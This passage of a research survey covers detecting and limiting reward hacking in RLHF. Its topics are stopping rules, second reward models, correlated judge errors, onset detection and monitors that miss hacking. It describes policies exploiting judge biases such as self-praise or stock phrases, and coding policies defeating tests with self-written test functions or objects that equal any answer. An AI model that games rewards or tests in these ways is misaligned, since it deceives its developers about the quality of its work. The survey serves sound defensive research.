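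The χ² term protects against rare outputs that barely affect the correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the starting model produces each of two reasonable answers 49 percent of the time and a worse one 2 percent of the time. The proxy correlates positively with quality but scores the worse answer highest. For a policy that always gives that answer, √χ² is 7, so at a correlation of 0.87 the bound is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds 3.5 standard deviations.

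A developer can estimate every term from sampled outputs and a set of true scores, but χ² grows so fast that the guarantee soon ends. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, the correlation is again 0.87, and the policy is the optimum under a KL penalty. The guaranteed gain is then 0.40 standard deviations at a KL of 0.5 nats and 0.17 at 1 nat, and the bound is negative by 2 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats, far beyond the point where the guarantee ends, although the true reward may well still be rising at those targets.

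Laidlaw and colleagues used the bound to design a training penalty on √χ², not a stopping rule. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². Both penalties prevented the drop, but the difference between their median scores is smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

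In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train directly for the worst case among all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. Their lower bound on the true gain becomes positive at the same point as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. Their bound also excludes policies that visit anything the starting policy never does, since the correlation does not limit the true reward there.

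Training for the worst case can also limit how much a language model improves. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared methods by the highest gold reward each reached on held-out prompts. Standard worst-case training peaked at 0.79, below ordinary PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27. Their own method reached 1.43. It minimizes regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same possible reward, so a policy isn't penalized for a reward under which every policy would do badly. A developer would still need a held-out measure of quality to find the checkpoint where each method peaked.

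## Stopping on a score the model is not trained on

A held-out score can fall while the proxy reward is still rising, so a developer can use it to detect overoptimization directly. The usual rule ends the run after k bad evaluations in a row. For this to work, the score must follow quality closely and be precise enough for the developer to distinguish a real decline from noise, but the developer doesn't need to estimate the angle between proxy and gold reward.

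### EvalStop

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, built this rule into a scheduler, the program that divides a cloud platform's GPUs among many customers' training jobs. For each job, the scheduler stores the previous held-out score and a counter that starts at 0. When a new score arrives, it takes these steps:

1. If the score is lower than the previous one, it adds 1 to the counter. Otherwise it resets the counter to 0.
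2. If the counter has reached k, it ends the job, releases the GPUs and keeps the checkpoint with the best score.
3. It hands the freed GPUs to an ordinary scheduling method, which assigns them to other jobs.

For RLHF jobs, k is 2. Zhang and colleagues first tried giving jobs a lower priority once their scores peaked. These jobs stayed in the system without finishing, and the average job took more than twice as long to complete as under an ordinary scheduler.

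The rule compares each score with the one before it, not with the best so far. Suppose a run scores 64, 60, 61, 57, 58 and 54 percent. Each small recovery resets the counter, so the run continues even though the score has fallen 10 points. A rule that counts evaluations since the best score would have ended the run at the third evaluation. Because of the resets, the best checkpoint can also be older than the last k evaluations. With scores of 64, 60, 63, 61 and 59, the run ends at the fifth evaluation, but the best checkpoint is from the first.

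Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator with 64 GPUs and 200 jobs, 80 percent of them RLHF. The simulator represented reward hacking in 60 percent of the RLHF jobs by making the held-out score peak between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fall. In the other 40 percent, which they called healthy, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The scheduler received the scores but no label showing which kind of job produced them.

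| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop with k = 2 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs with reward hacking, and recall is the share of jobs with reward hacking that the rule stopped. The loss rule did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at the same stage in both kinds of RLHF job. EvalStop also shortened the average completion time by 9.4 percent.

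Zhang and colleagues describe EvalStop's 1.5 percent false-alarm rate as a share of healthy RLHF jobs, but the table implies a larger denominator. The fixed-length rule stops every RLHF job, so its false-alarm rate on healthy RLHF jobs must be 100 percent. The table's figure of 64.5 percent is possible only if the count also includes the platform's other fine-tuning jobs, which that rule does not stop. On healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's rate works out to about 2.3 percent.

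Noisier scores made the rule less accurate. In the hacking runs, the score declined by 0.10 to 0.30. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, recall fell to 88.9 percent and the false-alarm rate rose to 7.2 percent, with the rule stopping about 11 percent of healthy RLHF jobs. At a standard deviation of 0.12, recall was 69.6 percent and the rule stopped about 22 percent of healthy RLHF jobs.

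The results also depended on how often the scheduler received a score. EvalStop saved 24.1 percent of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5 percent of a job, 9.9 percent with one every 15 percent (the default), and 0.7 percent with one every 30 percent. Evaluations at 30, 60 and 90 percent leave room for only one decline after the peak, so the rule can almost never stop a job. For the same reason, a k of 4 stopped only two jobs at the default interval.

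The 24.1 percent saving is suspiciously high. Stopping every RLHF job at 65 percent of its length, the average position of the hacking peak, saved 31.7 percent of computation, and about 57 percent of those jobs were hacking. Stopping only the hacking jobs, each exactly at its peak, would therefore save about 18 percent. To save 24 percent, the rule must have ended some jobs that were still improving. This is likely when evaluations are frequent, because the true change between two scores shrinks while the noise stays the same.

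### False alarms on a flat run

EvalStop's low false-alarm rate depends on the assumption that healthy runs keep rising. Suppose instead that a run has levelled off, so that its scores differ only by independent noise. Any k + 1 consecutive scores are then equally likely to appear in any order, and only one of the (k + 1)! possible orders is a straight decline. The probability of k straight declines in a given window of k + 1 scores is therefore

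1 / (k + 1)!

which is 1 in 6 for k = 2 and 1 in 24 for k = 3. A longer run contains more such windows, so the chance of a false alarm grows:

| Evaluations on a flat run | Chance of a stop with k = 2 | Chance of a stop with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

At EvalStop's default interval, a job has been evaluated six times by the time it is 90 percent complete. If the healthy jobs in the simulation had had flat scores, the rule would have stopped about half of them.

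The size of the noise doesn't affect these figures, since only the order of the scores matters. More test questions therefore don't help when the true score is flat, but they do when it is rising slowly. If the true score gains 1 point per evaluation and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the chance of two straight declines in three scores is about 6 percent. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error and makes such declines rarer.

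Noise that carries over from one evaluation to the next makes false alarms more likely. In the extreme case, where the score moves up or down by an independent random amount each time, the chance of two declines in a row is 1 in 4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such noise would probably raise their false-alarm rate.

A false alarm does little harm if the run would have stayed flat, and it saves computation. It does more harm if the plateau is temporary, as in the long runs on verifiable rewards that stalled and then improved after a reset. A developer can reduce the risk by raising k, or by counting an evaluation as bad only if the score is below the best one by more than the measurement error. Both changes delay the response to a real decline, but the delay matters less if the developer has saved earlier checkpoints.

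### Held-out scores in real runs

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in simulation, and they say the main missing test is replaying it on logs from real training runs. Other researchers have recorded held-out scores during real runs, and those curves are less tidy than the simulated ones.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies to solve school mathematics problems. The reward came from a language model that judged whether a solution was correct without seeing the answer key. Every 5 to 10 steps, Wang checked the policy's answers to the same 200 held-out problems against the key. These are the averages for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, from the start of training to step 150:

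| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

A decline rule suits the runs in the last two rows, where accuracy collapsed. With the largest judge, accuracy stayed level even though the judge went from accepting 16 percent of wrong answers in training to accepting 47 percent. A decline rule there would respond mostly to random changes in accuracy.

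Healthy training was also hard to recognize. When Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the answer key itself, accuracy rose by 5.4 points in 150 steps. The run was evaluated 20 times in that period, so the average gain between evaluations was below 0.3 points. Accuracy measured on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Reusing the same problems removes part of that error when comparing checkpoints, but probably not enough to make such small gains visible. A rule with k = 2 might well have stopped this run early.

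How the policy generates its test answers also affects the signal. Wang measured accuracy on greedy answers, where the policy always picks the most probable next token. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge gained only 3.5 points on this measure by step 50, which is within the margin of error. Its accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more consistently. A developer who watched only sampled answers would have seen a large improvement and continued.

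*ViCo* (2026), which presents a system that writes code to reproduce charts, extended training to 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. The score from GPT-4o, which was not part of the reward, fell from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. The paper found no sign of reward hacking and recommended stopping at 1,000 to 1,500 steps to save computation. A rule that stops training when the GPT-4o score declines might have ended the run at about the same time, but labeling the run as reward hacking would have been wrong.

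*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a case closer to the simulation. The reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed late in the run while the reward kept climbing. Stopping on validation accuracy could have avoided the collapse but would have left the weakness in the reward. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1 percent of prompts prevented the collapse, so the run could continue.

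### A second reward model

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key, so a developer can train a second reward model and use it only for evaluation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The "train" model supplied the reward, and the "test" model scored the same policy throughout the run.

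The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. With larger reward models, the policy trained on more samples before the scores diverged.

At the point of separation, the test score had not started to fall. According to Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, both scores in this experiment rose while the gap between them opened. A rule that waits for k declines would therefore have let the run continue. The developer could watch the gap instead:

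gap = (gain in train score) − (gain in test score),

with both gains measured from the starting model. If the train score has risen by 2.0 and the test score by 1.4, the gap is 0.6.

A gap shows that the train model overestimates the improvement, but quality may still be rising. In the example, the policy may really have improved by 1.4, and further training might improve it more. Stopping as soon as the gap appears is therefore cautious, while waiting for the test score to fall risks stopping too late.

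The lack of a gap is even weaker evidence. Let the train score be g + s + e₁ and the test score g + s + e₂, where g is gold reward, s is the error both models share, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors specific to each. The gap is e₁ − e₂, so it stays the same however large s grows. A growing s also raises the test score, which can hide a fall in g. Bai and colleagues recognized this and called their experiments inconclusive, because the two models might fail in the same way.

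### Errors that reward models share

Two reward models can differ in their underlying language model as well as in the comparisons they are trained on. To measure the effect of the underlying model, Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, pretrained five versions of T5, a language model, that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected as best. Reward models built on the same pretrained version as the selecting model rated those outputs higher than the others did.

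A test reward model is likely to share the mistakes of the reward model used for training if both are built on the same pretrained model. Bai and colleagues compared two reward models whose base models were trained on the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment may have understated reward hacking.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can also share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more cases in which further optimization made the policy worse than the T5 model's scores did.

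The researchers found some errors in every reward model they trained. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list form, but roughly half of the policy's answers were after training against an ensemble of five reward models. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less to get wrong. All five reward models favored these habits, so their agreement did not reveal the problem. The researchers' explanation is that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from their training data.

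Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results from an earlier experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, then optimized against either the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, gold reward did not decline even at n = 12,500. With PPO, the ensembles reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

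Coste and colleagues used preference labels from a gold reward model, some of them flipped at random, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements. Random flips affect each reward model somewhat differently, so taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement can catch the resulting errors. Errors that all the reward models learn from the same human choices are harder to catch. Both studies also used the ensemble as the training reward, and a developer who puts all five models into the reward has none left for an independent check.

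Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much a panel of J judges is worth if their errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.24, five judges are equivalent to about 2.6 judges with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.38, they are equivalent to about 2. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is about 4.2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

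*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of this size. Two judges trained from the same model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These errors were wrong verdicts rather than deviations in a score, so the formula only roughly estimates their effect. The measured benefit was even smaller than the formula's estimate, with the second seed adding only 0.11 to the effective number of judges.

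Choosing a judge from another company only partly avoids errors shared with the reward model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one may therefore make the check more accurate but less independent.

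Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 points. Its true quality might be 8, or 5 with a shared error of 3. In both cases the scores are the same and the judges agree completely. The developer can distinguish the cases only with outside evidence, such as an answer key or human ratings, or with an assumption about the error.

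*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges shared a doubt about some kind of answer, the policy trained on their verdicts learned to refuse. Using a panel of judges did not prevent this. A held-out judge with the same doubt would score those refusals as good answers.

### Benchmarks and human ratings

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid the judge's errors, though they usually measure something narrower than the quality the developer wants. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) tracked several benchmarks during PPO, including tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and stopped training early if any of them began to deteriorate.

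Watching several benchmarks increases the number of false alarms. If five benchmarks are all flat and their noise is independent, the chance that at least one falls between two evaluations is 97 percent. Even with k = 2, the chance that at least one declines twice in a row over three evaluations is 60 percent. A rule that stops training when any one benchmark declines therefore needs a larger k or a minimum size of decline for each benchmark. Averaging the benchmarks would reduce the noise, but small gains on some could offset a large loss on another.

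The choice of benchmark matters as much as its precision. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language models, describes reinforcement learning on precise instruction-following alone. Higher scores on IFEval, a test of that skill, came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. A developer who watched only IFEval would have seen no reason to stop. Training on a mixture of tasks raised IFEval scores about as much and kept AlpacaEval scores high.

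Periodic human ratings come closest to measuring gold reward directly. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare policies saved at different points in training, but described this as slow and expensive, which is why they also tried the second reward model. Smaller declines take many more ratings to detect. At a win rate of about 60 percent, with 500 comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of 6 points is barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 3-point drop equally well takes about 2,000 comparisons per checkpoint.

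Most developers could not collect that many ratings every few hundred steps. They can instead collect ratings at a few widely spaced checkpoints and use an automatic score in between. Comparing the ratings with the automatic score at those checkpoints also shows whether the score still follows human judgement.

### Practice in Llama 2 and Olmo 3

Meta combined several of these checks for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Its PPO runs lasted between 200 and 400 iterations, with "evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping". With a batch of 512 per iteration, a run used roughly 100,000 to 200,000 outputs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours.

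Meta does not specify what scored the answers to the held-out prompts, what counted as a bad evaluation, or how long training could continue after one. If the training reward model scored the answers, the scores could not reveal overoptimization, even though the prompts were new. To compare versions of the model, Meta first used scores from its latest reward models and later confirmed the major versions with human ratings.

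Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public preference data, to check that its own reward hadn't diverged from human preferences. Meta saw no divergence and suggested that regularly updating the reward models might have prevented it. But the main helpfulness reward model had also trained partly on public preference data, so the two models could have shared errors. GPT-4, which Meta considered more neutral, gave Llama 2 a smaller advantage over ChatGPT than Meta's own reward models did.

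One of Meta's human checks took almost no extra work. When Meta collected its next batch of comparisons, it drew answers from both the new model and the previous one, so the labellers' choices supplied training data and also showed whether the new model had got worse. This check comes too late to stop the run that produced the new model, but it can keep a worse model from becoming the basis for the next round.

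*Olmo 3* compared DPO runs trained on different numbers of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data did not help or made them worse. Mathematics scores on AIME 2024 were still improving when the other two began to fall. The paper describes this as consistent with theoretical work on the importance of early stopping in preference tuning.

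The Olmo team treated the number of pairs as a setting instead of using a patience rule. It trained separate models with different amounts of data and different learning rates, then picked the best using development evaluations. This takes more computation than stopping a single run, but a brief dip in the score can't end the search. For the everyday chat version, the team also read sample answers and accepted lower benchmark scores in exchange for shorter answers. The best number of pairs therefore depended on the team's priorities among chat, logic and mathematics, which a stopping rule can't determine.

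## Detecting the start of reward hacking from the training record

A developer who has no answer key or trusted judge can still stop a run based on evidence of reward hacking in the run's record, which includes the prompts, the policy's outputs, their scores and the saved checkpoints. The developer stops the run at the onset of hacking, the training step at which hacking becomes established. That step depends on how the developer defines "established".

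*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) places the start of reward hacking at the first step where at least half of the policy's outputs are hacks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires two signals to pass their thresholds together: the gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the shortcut.

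Wang and colleagues could measure the gap because they had planted the flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one language model grades each answer against a rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature:

proxy = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The average gap is therefore half the share of outputs that earn the bonus. The researchers tried gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which correspond to 16, 20 and 24 percent of outputs. SimHack's threshold of one half would correspond to a gap of 0.25.

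The second signal covers only outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, so shortcuts are more common in this group than among all outputs. Wang and colleagues combined the three gap thresholds with four thresholds for the second signal, from 15 to 30 percent, and used the most frequent of the 12 onsets. They smoothed both signals over five steps, including the two after each step, so detecting the onset during training would take at least two extra steps.

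The choice of threshold affects the stopping point most when hacking spreads slowly. In a run that rewarded a stock closing phrase in medical answers, the shortcut's share reached 20 percent at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111. In a run that rewarded a three-part layout, the smoothed share reached 20 percent at step 171, 25 percent at step 224 and 30 percent at step 311. Raising the threshold from 20 to 50 percent would have delayed the stop by less than 20 steps in the first run and by more than 140 in the second.

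### Which biases the policy exploits first

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks: following detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). On each task they planted one of four biases per run, which favoured particular words, a fixed layout, a warm tone or praise of the answer itself. Six of the eight runs developed hacking:

| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
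|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The other two runs rewarded a warm tone in instruction following and a fixed layout in medical answers. The researchers suspect these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time.

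The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to occur in good answers. If p is the share of good answers that contain it and q is the share of other answers that do, then

odds ratio = [ p / (1 − p) ] / [ q / (1 − q) ].

Wang and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. For example, a feature in 4 percent of good answers and 2 percent of the others has an odds ratio of about 2. Because GRPO reinforces above-average outputs, the clean score alone would make such a feature more common, and more outputs would then earn the bonus. When a feature occurs mainly in poor answers, their low clean scores offset part of the bonus and the feature spreads later.

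The two self-praise runs fit this explanation because they had the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship held at every bonus size, but their figures contradict this. At both sizes, the layout bias had a higher odds ratio than the medical word bias, yet its onset came more than 180 steps later. The odds ratio may help a developer decide which suspected biases to check first, but it can't predict the onset step.

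Hacking seems to spread faster after onset when the policy can produce the feature more easily. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in at least 95 percent of trials for words, tone and self-praise, but in only 66 percent for the layout. Hacking also spread unusually slowly in the layout run, so a late alarm would have done less harm there.

### The effect on the policy's abilities

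Wang and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the hacked policies with the starting model and with policies trained only on the clean score. They used IFBench, which tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares pairs of chat answers.

| Training | Instruction task: IFBench | Instruction task: Arena-Hard | Medical task: HealthBench | Medical task: Arena-Hard |
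|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Word bias | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Layout bias | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
| Tone bias | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The self-praise policy from the instruction task scored almost 10 points below the clean policy on IFBench, but slightly above the starting model on Arena-Hard. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may favor some of the same features that the policies had learned to produce. A rule that stops training after consecutive declines on Arena-Hard could therefore have missed the problem in this run. Arena-Hard did detect damage from the layout bias and from self-praise in medical answers.

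Two of the hacked medical policies still scored slightly higher on HealthBench than the starting model, but they had lost most of the improvement that clean training would have brought. Hacking can therefore begin without a policy falling below its starting quality.

### Finding the onset in a log

In an ordinary run, the developer has no clean score and doesn't know the judge's biases. Wang and colleagues built an agent to find the onset of reward hacking without this information. It can read each sample's step number, prompt, output, rubric and overall score, and run its own Python code. It typically compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears at several steps, and then searches more closely where the count rises. In one trial on the medical word bias, the agent found that answers increasingly ended with a "feel free" phrase and dated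 the onset to step 91, the same step as the reference.

The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that follow a fixed procedure. The table shows each detector's average errors over the runs in which it raised an alarm. The last column counts only the distance outside the range of plausible onsets.

| Detector | Runs missed, of 6 | Average error (steps) | Average distance outside range (steps) |
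|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 33 | 13 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 45 | 14 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 46 | 37 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 72 | 57 |
| Fixed monitor that also receives scores | 3 | 100 | 85 |

The fixed monitors read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three samples per step, and judged each step separately. They missed all three medical runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in many answers. Giving the monitors the scores did not solve this problem.

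Most of the best agent's error came from the layout bias, whose onset it dated 82 steps late, though still within the plausible range. Analyzing one log cost about five cents. When the researchers limited the number of tool calls, the agent often placed the onset near the end of the run. In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and reported step 631 instead of step 116. It also sometimes misidentified the cause when it got the date right. For example, one version dated the onset of medical self-praise to within a step but described the shortcut as a formatting template.

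These tests don't establish that the agent could stop a live run. It read complete logs, in which the late outputs made the shortcut obvious, whereas a live detector would have only the log so far. All six logs contained hacking, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for healthy runs. The results better support using the agent after a run has gone wrong, to find when the hacking began.

### Predicting the onset before training

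A developer can also estimate in advance when reward hacking will start and set a step limit before that point. To make such estimates, Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on programming problems under 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. The training reward came from running code, but it had a loophole. In most runs, the policy could pass by writing its own test function, and in the rest by hard-coding answers to the examples shown in the problem.

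SimHack, their simulator, keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the policy's next output is correct, a hack or neither. At each simulated step, it draws outputs for the scheduled problems and compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO does. It then updates the log-odds of correct answers and of hacks for every problem. Without a smoothing term, the update is

new Δ = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb,

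where Δ is the change in log-odds since training began and η reflects the learning rate. A and b depend on the outputs just drawn. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred, while b allows a rewarded hack on one problem to make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fit the effects behind A and b to recorded runs and can then simulate a new recipe many times without training a model.

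Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when reward hacking would start under eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5 percent and the correlation 0.67, so the onset varies a great deal by chance even when the recipe stays the same.

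One recipe had zero error in both averages, probably because its runs never reached the onset of reward hacking and the study recorded their last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to about 13 and 27 percent.

The median is a risky step limit, since half of the runs will reach their onset before it. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which only 20 percent of runs have reached onset. Their error measure for this prediction penalizes an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The error was 7.9 percent for SimHack and 8.3 percent for the five real runs, so SimHack's accuracy advantage nearly disappears for a cautious step limit.

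Simulation looks more useful for choosing between training recipes. The researchers designed several problem orders by hand and picked four that did well in simulation. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders. Before hacking began, the rate of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

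Reward hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few honest solutions to reinforce instead of hacks. Sampling more outputs per problem can also make hacking start earlier. If one output in 100 is a hack, a group of 16 has about a 15 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 47 percent chance.

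The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, slightly less than three runs of the larger model. The researchers also sampled 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems to estimate the initial probabilities. That is about a million outputs, 17 times as many as an average training run in the study used. The researchers don't report how many GPU-hours this sampling took.

SimHack also depends on reliable labels. Deng and colleagues identified hacks by running complete tests that the training reward did not enforce. A developer with such tests could run them on a sample of outputs during training, which is a more direct way to decide when to stop.

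### Questioning the policy about known exploits

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), look for a warning sign that appears before hacking becomes common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

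To calculate the PRIME score, they first collect solutions that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones. At each checkpoint, they show the policy these same solutions and ask whether each is correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two judge models rate each response from 0 to 5. The score is

Φ = share of solutions for which all three responses score at least 4.

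If 70 of 200 solutions meet this standard, Φ is 0.35, the alarm threshold used by Beigi and colleagues. On average, Φ reached this threshold near step 124. Hacking became sustained, at 25 percent or more of outputs in two consecutive evaluations, near step 164. Even among checkpoints where less than 5 percent of outputs were hacks, those with a high Φ averaged a hacking rate of 37 percent 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with a low Φ.

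Φ reached its alarm level forty steps before sustained hacking began, which was too late to stop training at the best policy. The pass rate on the complete tests had already peaked at 49 percent near step 100, and it later fell to 12 percent. Between the peak and sustained hacking, the policy produced more solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

The alarm level may not transfer to other models either. Beigi and colleagues chose 0.35 to describe their own runs, although they found the same order of events at nearby levels. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished training with a higher Φ than the 14-billion-parameter model, 0.82 against 0.78, but a lower hacking rate, 48 percent against 65 percent.

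The score also stays high after hacking stops. In one experiment, the researchers switched to the complete tests near step 180, and hacking fell from 40 percent of outputs to 3 percent while Φ remained around 0.73. A rule based on Φ alone would have kept flagging a policy that had largely returned to honest solutions. But when the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score appears to measure whether the policy can identify an exploit, rather than whether it currently uses one.

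Beigi and colleagues obtained a slightly earlier signal from the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the activations for high-rated and low-rated responses, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, and measured how far each checkpoint's activations lay along it. They calculated the direction from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become established, so this version could give advance warning only in later runs. Both versions also require examples of exploits that complete tests have identified.

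### Editing outputs and scoring them again

An evaluator stress test looks for signs that the reward depends more on presentation than on substance. The developer takes outputs from a checkpoint and makes two edited versions of each. One changes the format but preserves the content, for instance by removing headings. The other preserves the format but damages the content, for instance by deleting a necessary step. The judge then scores all three, which gives two averages:

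format sensitivity = average of [ original score − score after the format edit ]

content sensitivity = average of [ original score − score after the content edit ].

Suppose format sensitivity rises from 0.1 to 0.6 between two checkpoints, while content sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the judge has not changed, the policy has moved toward outputs that get more of their score from formatting. A developer could set an alarm to trigger when format sensitivity exceeds content sensitivity. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on such tests covered DPO and systems other than language models, leaving reinforcement learning against a rubric largely unexplored.

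*MAWILE* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing model judges with edits of this kind, cautions that the method measures a judge's sensitivity, not its correctness. A judge that consistently gives a wrong answer a high score can look stable. The result also depends on the choice of edits. In CHERRL's self-praise runs, removing the praise would lower an answer's score by 0.5 points, but removing headings would leave the bonus intact, so the test would expose the bias only if it included an edit that removes praise. Language models can write more varied edits, but an edit meant to change only an answer's format may also change its meaning.

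### Outliers inside the reward model

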